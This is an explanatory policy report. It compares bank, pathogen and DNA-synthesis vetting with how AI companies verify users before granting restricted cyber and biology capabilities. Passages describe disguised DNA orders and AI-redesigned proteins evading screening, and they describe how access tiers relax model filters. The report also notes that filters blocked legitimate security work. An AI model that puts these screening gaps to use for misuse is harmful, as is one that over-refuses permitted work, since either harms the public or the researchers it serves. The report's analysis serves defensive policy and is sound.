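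Reports do even less to stop criminals when banks file them late. Fortune's *Global bank stocks tumble following FinCEN Files revelations* (2020) describes leaked records in which banks moved money for people they could not identify and often reported it years later. A bank that repeatedly reports a customer but keeps the account open has met its duty to report, but it has not stopped the customer from moving money.

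### Who loses an account

Institutions worldwide spend an estimated $200 billion to $400 billion a year on compliance. These estimates come largely from industry surveys and leave out the effects on customers whom banks turn away.

When banks drop a whole group of customers instead of judging each one, they call it de-risking. Charities working in war zones are likely to be dropped because they send money to places where armed groups operate. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, which represents American non-profits, found that two-thirds of those working abroad had trouble with banks, including delayed transfers and closed accounts.

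Migrants lose cheap ways to send money home. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of companies that transferred money to Somalia, which had almost no formal banks and where families received more than $1 billion a year from relatives abroad. Banks near the US border with Mexico also closed the accounts of small businesses that handled a lot of cash. The GAO estimated that about 80% of these banks closed some accounts between 2014 and 2016 because of money-laundering risk.

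Some of these customers may have been laundering money, and banks rarely publish their reasons. But cutting off a group can defeat the purpose of the checks, because money that moves by courier or through an unlicensed dealer leaves no bank record for investigators.

### The American retreat on company ownership

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to end the anonymity that Findley and colleagues had found easy to buy in the United States. Most companies would have had to tell FinCEN who owned them, but FinCEN exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent on 11 August 2026. It will also delete what Americans have already filed, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*. Foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report their foreign owners.

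Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the change as relief for millions of law-abiding business owners. The reporting requirement did burden them, and a register without verification might have filled with false names, as Britain's did. On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* explains their argument that FinCEN had in effect rewritten the law, and that deleting the records could deprive investigators of evidence. It was unclear whether the deletion had begun.

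Any provider that accepts a business registration number, as Anthropic does, learns from it only that a company exists, not who controls it.

### Fines for only one kind of mistake

Regulators can fine a bank billions of dollars for serving criminals. They have rarely fined one for turning away an honest customer. Suppose that a bank considers only its own money. It will refuse a customer when

p × F > m

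where *p* is the chance that the customer leads to a penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty and *m* is the profit from the account. Take a charity whose account earns the bank $200 a year. If there is a 1 in 20,000 chance of a $10 million penalty, the expected penalty is $500, so the bank closes the account. The charity may lose far more than the bank saves, but its loss appears nowhere in the calculation. If an unjustified refusal cost the bank $400, it would keep the account, because $500 is less than $600.

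Banks also have an incentive to report too much, because an unnecessary report takes some staff time, while a missing one can bring a large fine. Fortune notes that banks flagged far more transactions after heavy fines in the 2010s. The economist Előd Takáts has compared this to crying wolf, since each extra report makes the important ones harder to find. In October 2025, American regulators tried to ease the pressure by confirming that banks don't have to document every decision not to file a report.

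The formula does not explain why banks in *Banking Bad?* ignored the promised revenue. Many may simply follow a routine. Large fines have not guaranteed good monitoring. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and faced more than $3 billion in penalties, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026). US prosecutors said it had left about 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years. A bank can refuse small customers out of caution and still cut spending on the systems that would catch large criminals.

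AI companies would face the same incentives under any law that punished them, or the cloud-computing firms they rent from, only for missed cases. Bad publicity can have a similar effect without a law. A cyberattack by an approved user would make headlines, but a biologist who waited two months for a refusal would not.

Governments have begun to protect bank customers from wrongful refusals and account closures. EU law gives legal residents a right to a basic payment account, with exceptions for money-laundering risk. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to look for banks that had closed accounts for political or religious reasons, and to penalise them where appropriate. An AI access scheme could include deadlines for decisions, written reasons and an appeal to someone outside the team that made the decision. A regulator could also copy the shell-company experiment by sending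 providers honest and dishonest test applicants, to measure both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals.

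## Has vetting of biologists and DNA buyers worked?

Vetting has probably kept some people away from the most dangerous pathogens, but it can't reveal whether a qualified scientist means harm. Checks on people who order synthetic DNA are weaker. In the best-known test, 36 of 38 companies shipped material they should have questioned. Vetting in biology is the closest precedent for AI access rules because it controls skilled work and most of the people it checks are professionals with good reasons to do that work.

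### How the United States vets laboratories

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, used false credentials to order plague bacteria by post from a supplier of laboratory microbes. The supplier's staff grew suspicious when he rang to complain about slow delivery, and alerted the authorities. No law stopped a private person from owning plague bacteria, so prosecutors charged him with fraud.

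Congress ordered controls on transfers of dangerous microbes the next year. After someone mailed anthrax to news organisations and politicians in 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession and to each person with access. The Federal Select Agent Program now enforces them for listed pathogens and toxins, including anthrax, smallpox, foot-and-mouth disease and ricin.

A laboratory that wants to work with a listed agent must name the agents, the people, the rooms and the planned work. Inspectors visit before it receives a certificate. Under the U.S. Code, the laboratory itself decides which staff have a legitimate need for access and sends their names to the government. The FBI then runs a security risk assessment, which is an electronic search of records for legal bars such as a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or unlawful presence in the country. An approval lasts three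 years. The laboratory also needs permission for each transfer and for a few especially risky kinds of experiment.

About half of the registered organisations hold Tier 1 agents, which have the greatest potential for deliberate mass harm. Since 2013 these organisations have also had to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and to keep assessing them afterwards.

| Federal Select Agent Program, 2024 | Number |
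|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230 |
| People with approval at the end of the year | 8,902 |
| Approvals and renewals granted | 4,210 |
| People refused | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases, including exposures of staff | 273 |

The FBI check refused about one person for every 234 it approved. Of the 18 people refused, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had criminal convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one had been ruled mentally unfit by a court or other authority. The recorded reasons did not include links to terrorism. All four people who appealed lost. These refusals mostly show that the check finds ordinary problems in official records, though it may also deter people who expect to fail it.

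None of the 273 releases caused an illness, and eight of the nine losses were record-keeping problems. In the ninth, the laboratory later recovered the missing material. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the releases. Many such laboratories test samples from patients and learn only afterwards that a sample contained a listed microbe.

The programme carried out 196 inspections for 230 organisations. Export officials watch their users far less closely, checking fewer than 1% of exported items. The programme's inspectors still missed a serious failure at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. For about a decade, Dugway sent out anthrax samples that it wrongly believed it had killed. Nearly 200 laboratories had received them by the time a private laboratory discovered the problem in 2015.

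Biological attacks are too rare to show whether the programme has prevented any. The best evidence that access to pathogens matters comes from Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that later attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin. Its members included a trained virologist, Seiichi Endo. In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, partly because the cult had only a weakened strain used in animal vaccines. It also made other mistakes, so a more dangerous strain might not have been enough.

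### The anthrax letters and the insider problem

The 2001 anthrax letters infected at least 22 people and killed five, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, and at least 30,000 others needed preventive antibiotics. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. He had spent years working on anthrax vaccines and had helped the FBI examine the letters. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case.

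The FBI's conclusion remains in dispute. Investigators traced the spores to a flask in Ivins's care, but other people had access to its contents. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it. The GAO later criticised the statistical analysis behind the genetic tests. The FBI had also spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who received a government settlement worth $5.8 million.

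If the FBI was right, no check of identity, employer, qualifications or purpose would have stopped Ivins, because he could have answered every question truthfully. He also kept working at the institute for several years after the FBI began its security risk assessments in 2003. Even if the FBI was wrong about him, an insider seems the most likely culprit, because only a few laboratories held the strain in the letters.

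Psychiatric checks might have raised an alarm about Ivins. A panel of mostly psychiatric experts reviewed his medical records and concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. But psychiatric screening is a poor way to find a very rare attacker. Suppose one of the 8,902 approved people is dangerous, and an assessment has a 90% chance of identifying that person but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 445 harmless people. If being flagged ended a person's career, others would also have a reason to avoid psychiatric help.

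Inventories are also of limited use. A chemical seller can notice a missing drum, but because microbes multiply, a laboratory may not be able to tell from its records that someone has taken a trace of them. Laboratories therefore depend on staff who notice worrying behaviour and feel able to report it.

AI companies can rarely judge a scientist's intent either. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people may have used its models to support biological weapons work, two of them involving researchers studying how to enhance dangerous viruses.

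### What the rules did to research

Dias, Casman and colleagues (2010) counted American papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002, and used co-author lists to trace who worked with whom. Output rose, new researchers joined, and more institutions took part, although many scientists had feared that the rules would drive people out of the field. The work did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper laboratories.

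The effect on foreign collaboration was mixed. Joint papers with scientists abroad increased for Ebola but declined for anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria. Researchers also left the field faster than before. Dias and colleagues found no such change in their comparison group, researchers who studied *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium.

Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* quotes Casman as saying that $1 million of funding produced an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and three afterwards. The cost of an anthrax paper therefore rose from about $59,000 to $333,000. The cost of an Ebola paper roughly doubled.

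It is hard to say how much of this increase the rules caused, because government funding for the field was also growing rapidly. The biodefence research budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases grew from $200 million in 2001 to an average of $1.6 billion a year, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. If anthrax funding also grew eightfold and the extra money produced only 41% more papers, output would fall from 17 papers per million dollars to three, even with no added costs from the new rules. Some of the new money probably went into buildings and vaccine development, which produce few papers per dollar.

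The comparison with *Klebsiella* cannot separate the effect of the new rules from the effect of the extra funding, because *Klebsiella* research had neither the rules nor the same surge in funding. A better comparison would be a pathogen that received biodefence funding but stayed off the controlled list.

Scientists' accounts suggest that the rules caused at least some of the extra cost. Some told Casman that their work took twice as long and that research money was going on guards, cameras and walls. They had to record exact volumes even when moving a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army institute where Ivins had worked, said that clearance to enter its most secure laboratory took her about a month in 1998. By 2010 new staff waited six to nine months to enter even the less secure training laboratory. Hensley had also spent nine months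 trying to get a virus sample from Germany. The Army adds its own requirements to the federal ones, so civilian scientists may have had shorter waits.

The programme can still be slow. One of the seven new organisations it approved in 2024 had applied in 2019. The number of registered organisations has generally fallen since 2015, though the three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents.

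These delays may themselves create a risk. According to *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, the scientists Casadevall and Relman warned that the rules could hinder research on treatments and vaccines and so leave society more vulnerable to an attack.

### Checking orders for DNA

Controls on samples matter less if someone can build a virus from its published genetic sequence. A customer sends a gene synthesis company a sequence as text, and the company makes the DNA and mails it back. Researchers use this DNA to make many products, including vaccines and diagnostic tests.

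US government guidance recommends three checks, which the Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* describes as customer screening, sequence screening and follow-up screening. If a vaccine company orders part of an influenza gene, the seller confirms the company's identity and uses software to compare the sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. A match is often a false alarm, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. A biologist reviews any flagged order and may ask about the project and its biosafety approval. The seller can then ship the order or refuse it.

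Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was one of the first companies to screen DNA orders. In 2009 several firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to a common set of checks and handle an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis.

In October 2023 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested these checks, with the FBI's approval, by ordering lightly disguised DNA from 38 companies. The sequences came from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed over 50 million people, and from the gene for ricin. The buyer used a false name, had no ties to influenza research and claimed to work for an organisation that did no laboratory experiments. *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (Esvelt, 2024) reports that 36 of the 38 companies shipped the DNA, and that together they supplied enough to make the virus three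 times over. Only one company detected a possible hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval, according to Quillette's *AI and the Bioweapon Threat* (2026). Twelve of the consortium's 13 members shipped without questions.

The customer check should have caught the order even when the software missed the sequence, because the buyer's supposed employer had no obvious use for DNA. The EU's rules on explosives ingredients require sellers to compare a purchase with the buyer's trade in this way.

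The companies broke no law. In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) explain that the select agent rules cover complete sequences that can produce a listed virus but not partial ones. They want the government to regulate partial sequences as select agents too. This would close the gap, but it could impose FBI checks and inspections on many laboratories that use small, harmless parts of listed organisms.

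The result shows that companies failed to stop a buyer who knew what to disguise. It does not show that a novice could have made the virus, since Edison and colleagues say the DNA was enough for a skilled individual to make it. Companies may have improved since 2023. But the Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* describes another order, for a short fragment of the Ebola genome, which was delivered to a shared office without anyone asking questions. The institute wants 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests, and the companies in the 2023 test fell far short of that.

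### When AI redesigns a protein

Screening software flags sequences that resemble known threats. AI design tools can propose a protein with a substantially different sequence that might still have the same function, so the software may miss it.

Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested this weakness on computers. They used AI tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. Thousands of variants got through. The team then worked with the makers to fix the programs before publishing the results in *Science*.

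After the repair, the software caught 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work, according to GlobalSpec. This figure does not measure how many dangerous proteins a criminal could obtain, because the team made none of the variants in a laboratory, and some that looked dangerous might have done nothing.

The repair shows that defenders can respond quickly when software makers cooperate and the problem stays confidential until they fix it. It will be harder to recognise a harmful protein that resembles nothing in the database. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre called predicting such threats a significant challenge.

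Wittmann and colleagues also used a form of tiered verification for their own results. They kept the most sensitive data out of the published paper and gave it to IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva. IBBIS checks who an applicant is and why they want the data before releasing it.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the select agent rules are binding, and companies need a licence to export certain genes. But federal guidance on screening DNA orders has been voluntary since it appeared in 2010. A 2024 White House policy would have required federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version.

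Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a stronger proposal, U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), on 29 January. It would require DNA companies to screen orders and verify customers' identities. Auditors would examine the companies' systems, and testers would place surprise orders like those in the MIT experiment. Companies would also have to support a way to detect orders split among several sellers without exposing honest customers' private data. According to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, fines could reach $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for an organisation. The bill went to a Senate committee and had moved no further by July 2026.

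AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says the bill would cover every provider that sells to American customers. This would keep foreign sellers from undercutting American ones by screening less. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan and members of both parties also support screening, but the law still does not require it.

In Britain, a 2001 act requires laboratories to tell the government before they keep or use listed pathogens and toxins, and it lets ministers order them to deny a particular person access. The country's guidance on screening DNA orders, published in October 2024, is voluntary.

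EU law requires licences to export some genetic material, while most rules on laboratory security are national. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make sellers of synthetic DNA screen orders and check that customers have a legitimate need. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal before it becomes law.

### What a check costs the seller and the buyer

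Software can compare a sequence with a database very cheaply, and some groups offer screening tools free. Most of the seller's expense comes from the staff who examine flagged orders. If the software itself is free, the average cost of screening an order is:

C = f × h × w

where *f* is the share of orders that the software flags, *h* is the hours that a biologist spends on each flagged order, and *w* is the cost of an hour's work. Suppose that the software flags 2% of orders and a biologist spends an hour on each at a cost of $100. Screening then costs an average of $2 per order, or 1% of the price of a $200 order. If cheaper synthesis cuts the price to $20, the same check takes 10%. This is one reason why DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall (2017), in *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited*, reported doubts about whether voluntary screening could continue.

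Screening costs the seller $2 per order, but a flagged customer can lose far more. If a two-week wait leaves a scientist who costs $2,000 a week with nothing to do, the delay costs $4,000.

Small laboratories are more likely to face such delays. A university researcher can ask the biosafety office for a letter, but a start-up or community laboratory may have no such office. Foreign customers may have equivalent documents that the seller's staff cannot read or verify, and may also have to wait for an export licence. Some customers will order from a less careful company instead, so the careful company loses a sale and the order goes unchecked.

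DNA companies therefore face nearly the opposite incentive to banks. They risk no fine for shipping an unregulated sequence to the wrong person, but each difficult question they ask a customer may lose them a sale. Esvelt says the industry's consortium has asked Congress for regulation, and that its members have no one to tell them which researchers and projects are legitimate.

A shared register of approved customers could provide that information. It would help small and foreign laboratories most, because they could be vetted once instead of separately by every seller. However, anyone who stole or misused an approval could order from every participating company until someone noticed.

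## How do AI companies verify users of restricted capabilities today?

Anthropic and OpenAI check customers roughly the way a European chemical seller checks a business buyer. They ask for proof of identity, company details and an account of the work, and they reserve the riskiest capabilities for organisations. As of December 2026, they ask professional users for more than the EU law on explosives ingredients requires, including information about computer security and often past work. But each company writes its own rules and reviews its own decisions, and a refused applicant cannot appeal to anyone outside the company.

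### Anthropic's tiers for security work

Fable and Mythos are the same model, so approval changes only what the filters let through. When the filters flag a request to Fable, the system often passes it to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that in September the public could use Fable to look for flaws in software, but requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests (authorised break-ins to find weaknesses) went to the weaker Opus models. Approved customers can use Mythos for such work.

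By May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some customers from its filters after staff checked each one's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. In April 2026 it gave a selected group access to Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, through Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the group had about 50 participants at launch, including Microsoft and Nvidia. Those added in June included power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 6 October that these members would move to the top tier of an enlarged Cyber Verification Program, which until then had only one level of access.

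The table shows the tiers as Anthropic describes them.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Tests of critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
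| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of a security programme or testing record | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of work the middle tier blocks |
| Users | No default cap | 75 | 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced weekly | Stronger login, company accounts and devices, background checks, limits on outgoing network traffic | Also single sign-on and malware protection |
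| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Same | Same |
| Work for clients | Separate approval, for a service or a limited product | Separate approval, for a service | Separate approval, for a service |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| US government's part | None stated | None stated | Joint review of every applicant |
| Banned | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, stated malicious intent | Same | Same |

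From 15 December, Defense Access will also require a login method that a fake website cannot capture, and will stop accepting long-lived access keys.

Anthropic takes the applicant's word for many of the security controls. An organisation that wants Red Team Access attests that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices, much as a buyer signs an end-use certificate. Anthropic can enforce a few controls itself, for example by keeping access switched off while an account still allows the wrong kind of key, but it can't see whether a firm actually checked its testers' backgrounds. Evidence of previous work is harder to fake, because Anthropic prefers records it can look up independently, such as public registries and certification directories. A screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

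Retention also varies by customer. Organisations that already have an exemption can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic storing their exchanges. Anthropic is also building a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the exchanges in the customer's own cloud storage and runs automated monitoring there. By default, the customer's staff would do any human review. This suits customers such as banks that must keep confidential data under their own control. It is weaker against misuse by the customer itself, because the reviewers would work for the organisation responsible.

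Anthropic does not say whether US officials can veto an applicant for the top tier, but the government has influenced who could use Mythos before. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, and the company restored it to a set of American organisations after the government approved.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Its first users were given access to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model whose filters sometimes blocked legitimate security work. On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer requests, for vetted security companies and researchers. In August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak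 Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for more offensive testing.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid account and show a government identity document to Persona, an identity-checking company. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

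Individuals must also log in with a hardware security key, a small device that they plug in or tap and that holds a secret nobody can copy. OpenAI first announced this rule for 1 September but later gave existing users until 1 October. The key makes it much harder for a thief to take over a verified account, but it doesn't stop the verified person from lending both the account and the key to someone else.

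An organisation first fills in an application form. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that Persona then runs a "Know Your Business" check on the company, and OpenAI itself then assesses whether the applicant is eligible and suitable. Red needs separate approval and single sign-on, which lets an employer control its staff's logins centrally. A large contract does not guarantee access.

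OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what each access level unlocks. A user asked for a demonstration exploit for a published software flaw. The standard GPT-5.5 refused. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a harmless target to try it on, but would not use it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also built a tool for the live test.

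The gap between Blue and Red was still large in August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard access and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. The test didn't measure how much harm the answers could do, but it suggests that an impostor who passed the individual check would have gained little help with the most offensive work.

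The rules for the GPT-6 models are stricter again. OpenAI listed them in November as follows.

| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

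The exception covers Blue users who work in an organisation with Red approval. For all other Blue users, including individuals, verification makes no difference on the newest models. Organisations that reach GPT-6 Cyber through their own software must normally connect from approved internet addresses.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company also reduces access for accounts it assesses as higher risk, with the model refusing a broader range of their cyber requests. A chemical seller can turn away a suspicious customer, but it cannot easily sell that customer a weaker version of the same product without disclosing the change.

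### Broad access or narrow access?

The two companies began with different ideas about who should decide which users get access. OpenAI wrote in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and planned to automate the decisions over time. It reasons that the risk depends on the user as well as the model. Small organisations need protection too, and case-by-case selection would tend to favour firms that the AI company already knows.

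OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) also predicted that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. If attackers will have good tools anyway, making defenders wait months for approval puts them at a disadvantage.

Anthropic drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar forecast. It wanted a small group to repair the most important software before attackers got comparable models. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk arises when a user can prompt the model directly and try to steer it towards harm. Anthropic therefore offers many customers the model's results without direct access to the model. Claude Security, for example, uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer cannot ask it for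 an exploit.

Anthropic's approach has the advantage of depending less on judging people. The FBI check on laboratory staff refused very few applicants and could not detect intent, and an automated passport check will not do better. But an attacker can also use a list of flaws in someone else's code, so Anthropic still has to make sure that customers scan only code they own. OpenAI also offers a code-scanning tool, so the difference between the two companies is one of emphasis.

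The drawback of narrow access is that a company picks who gets an advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) applied this criticism to both firms, since each helps decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. OpenAI's objective criteria reduce the problem more for Blue than for Red, where the company also judges how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general.

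In practice the two schemes have become more alike, and their treatment of individuals has partly reversed. An independent researcher with Anthropic's Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2 with relaxed filters for defensive work, while one with Daybreak Blue must use GPT-6.2 Astra with its standard safeguards. The two companies' filters may block different requests, so this doesn't show which researcher can do more.

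OpenAI's change followed a jump in capability. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, meaning the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and said that Blue users would follow, but most Blue users were still waiting in November. OpenAI seems to have aimed for broad access only while it thought a mistaken approval would do limited damage.

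### Access for biologists

Anthropic's cyber programme leaves the biology filters in place, so biologists need a separate approval. Fable answers most health and classroom questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports a change that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, but professional research questions still went to the Opus models.

The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers access to Mythos with filters designed for professional research and development. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by August. Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to a set of American organisations, but by November life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2.

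One of OpenAI's several routes is the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for selected institutions that already have a contract with the company. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before it lets the models give more detailed answers, and it still blocks anything linked to weaponisation.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form for vetted organisations that want to use the company's general models. Applicants must prove their identity, their employer and their authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. Most of the DNA companies in the 2023 MIT experiment did not check for that fit.

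The form also includes questions about insider threats, covering channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access and a named person who watches for such threats. The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. European chemical sellers have the same deadline for reporting suspicious buyers to the authorities, but OpenAI's customer must report its own staff to its supplier. An honest university would probably comply, but a laboratory whose director was responsible for the misuse would not.

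GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, relies most heavily on vetting. OpenAI trained version 5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and calls trusted access the primary safeguard. A mistaken approval could therefore matter more here than in a programme where the model still refuses such questions.

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a related scheme that sponsors access for developers of defences against outbreaks and biological attacks. The scheme is open to qualified applicants from any country. One early participant, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, works on screening DNA orders. OpenAI has also extended GPT-Rosalind to selected public health and biodefence teams in the US and allied governments.

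### Google and the Chinese developers

Google also restricts some cyber capabilities, but much less detail is public. The analyst firm Futurum Group says in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* that Google puts the most cyber-capable configuration of Gemini 3.8 Flash behind a separate access tier.

The main Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, have no publicly known comparable programme. Both have released open-weight models, and customer checks cannot control who uses them. A refused applicant may therefore be able to use one of these models instead, though how much that matters depends on how far they lag behind the restricted ones.

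### A small testing firm applies

Suppose a six-person penetration-testing firm in Ohio wants Anthropic's Red Team Access. The owner opens an account under the company's email domain and applies as a business. She goes through the same identity and company checks as the hospital group described earlier, and may also have to take a live selfie.

A well-known firm could then prove its expertise with one item, such as a recognised testing accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw. This firm has neither, so it needs four items: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a client reference, redacted contract or redacted test report from the past 12 months.

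These requirements address a weakness that the shell-company experiments exposed. A company registered last week would fail the age test, and one that exists only on paper would struggle to produce certified testers and a client. An honest start-up would also fail. Its founders could apply for Defense Access, but that tier does not cover penetration testing.

The owner attests to the security controls and submits the application. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that while it waits.

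Approval covers almost none of the firm's paid work, because by default the programme allows an organisation to test only its own systems. To work for clients, the firm must apply again, explaining how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. A company officer must sign off. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. Clients may receive only finished reports that the firm's staff have reviewed, and may not prompt the model themselves.

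Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program was simpler before October. In September, Anthropic e-mailed the small company Fintable to say that basic penetration testing and similar work would "no longer be blocked by default" on its account (*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026). Since October, the programme has placed penetration testing in its middle tier, which requires a longer list of evidence and controls.

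The owner switches on access for the testers named in the application. Four months later, automated monitoring flags a session in which one of them asks for an exploit against a system that does not seem to belong to any client. A human reviewer can read the stored exchange, but it may not show whether the test was authorized. The best evidence would be the client's written permission, which is probably in the firm's files.

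If Anthropic concludes that the firm broke its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion". Its published rules don't guarantee the firm a hearing, a deadline for the review or a reviewer who wasn't involved in the original decision. An unexplained suspension could be expensive for a firm that has sold months of work that depends on the model, even if Anthropic later restores access.

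The firm could try OpenAI instead, but it would have to join a partner programme because ordinary Daybreak approval excludes security services for outside customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists partners such as Accenture, IBM and the testing specialist SpecterOps. Partners can use the models on a client's behalf, but the client does not get access.

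### What a chemical regime would add

The Ohio firm has met a version of all seven parts of a chemical control regime. The table compares them with the older rules.

| Part | What the firm met | What chemical or pathogen rules would add |
|---|---|---|
| List | Kinds of work that each tier allows | A list set in law, which a company cannot change alone |
| Threshold | Three tiers | A limit that a laboratory can measure |
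| Identity check | Photo ID, business registration | For pathogens, a government search of criminal records |
| Declared purpose | Description of the work, proof of past jobs | A signed statement covering each new kind of purchase |
| Records | Stored exchanges, in most cases | Access for inspectors |
| Suspicious-transaction reports | Flags that the provider reviews | A duty to inform a public authority |
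| Penalties | Loss of access | Fines or prosecution |

The AI checks are stronger than the chemical ones in some rows. A furniture restorer who buys peroxide does not have to provide a client reference, and the seller never sees how the buyer uses it. The main gaps in the AI checks concern what happens after a company refuses an applicant or an applicant lies.

Refused applicants cannot appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic allows a new application after seven days. OpenAI said in August that its verification did not support retries or appeals. By November it was offering some people another attempt, but its support staff still could not override a decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has admitted that an automated system's mistake led it to remove access from a group of Blue users. One of those users wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical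 issue* (2026) that they were then found ineligible when checked again. The American pathogen programme, by contrast, lets people appeal against a refusal.

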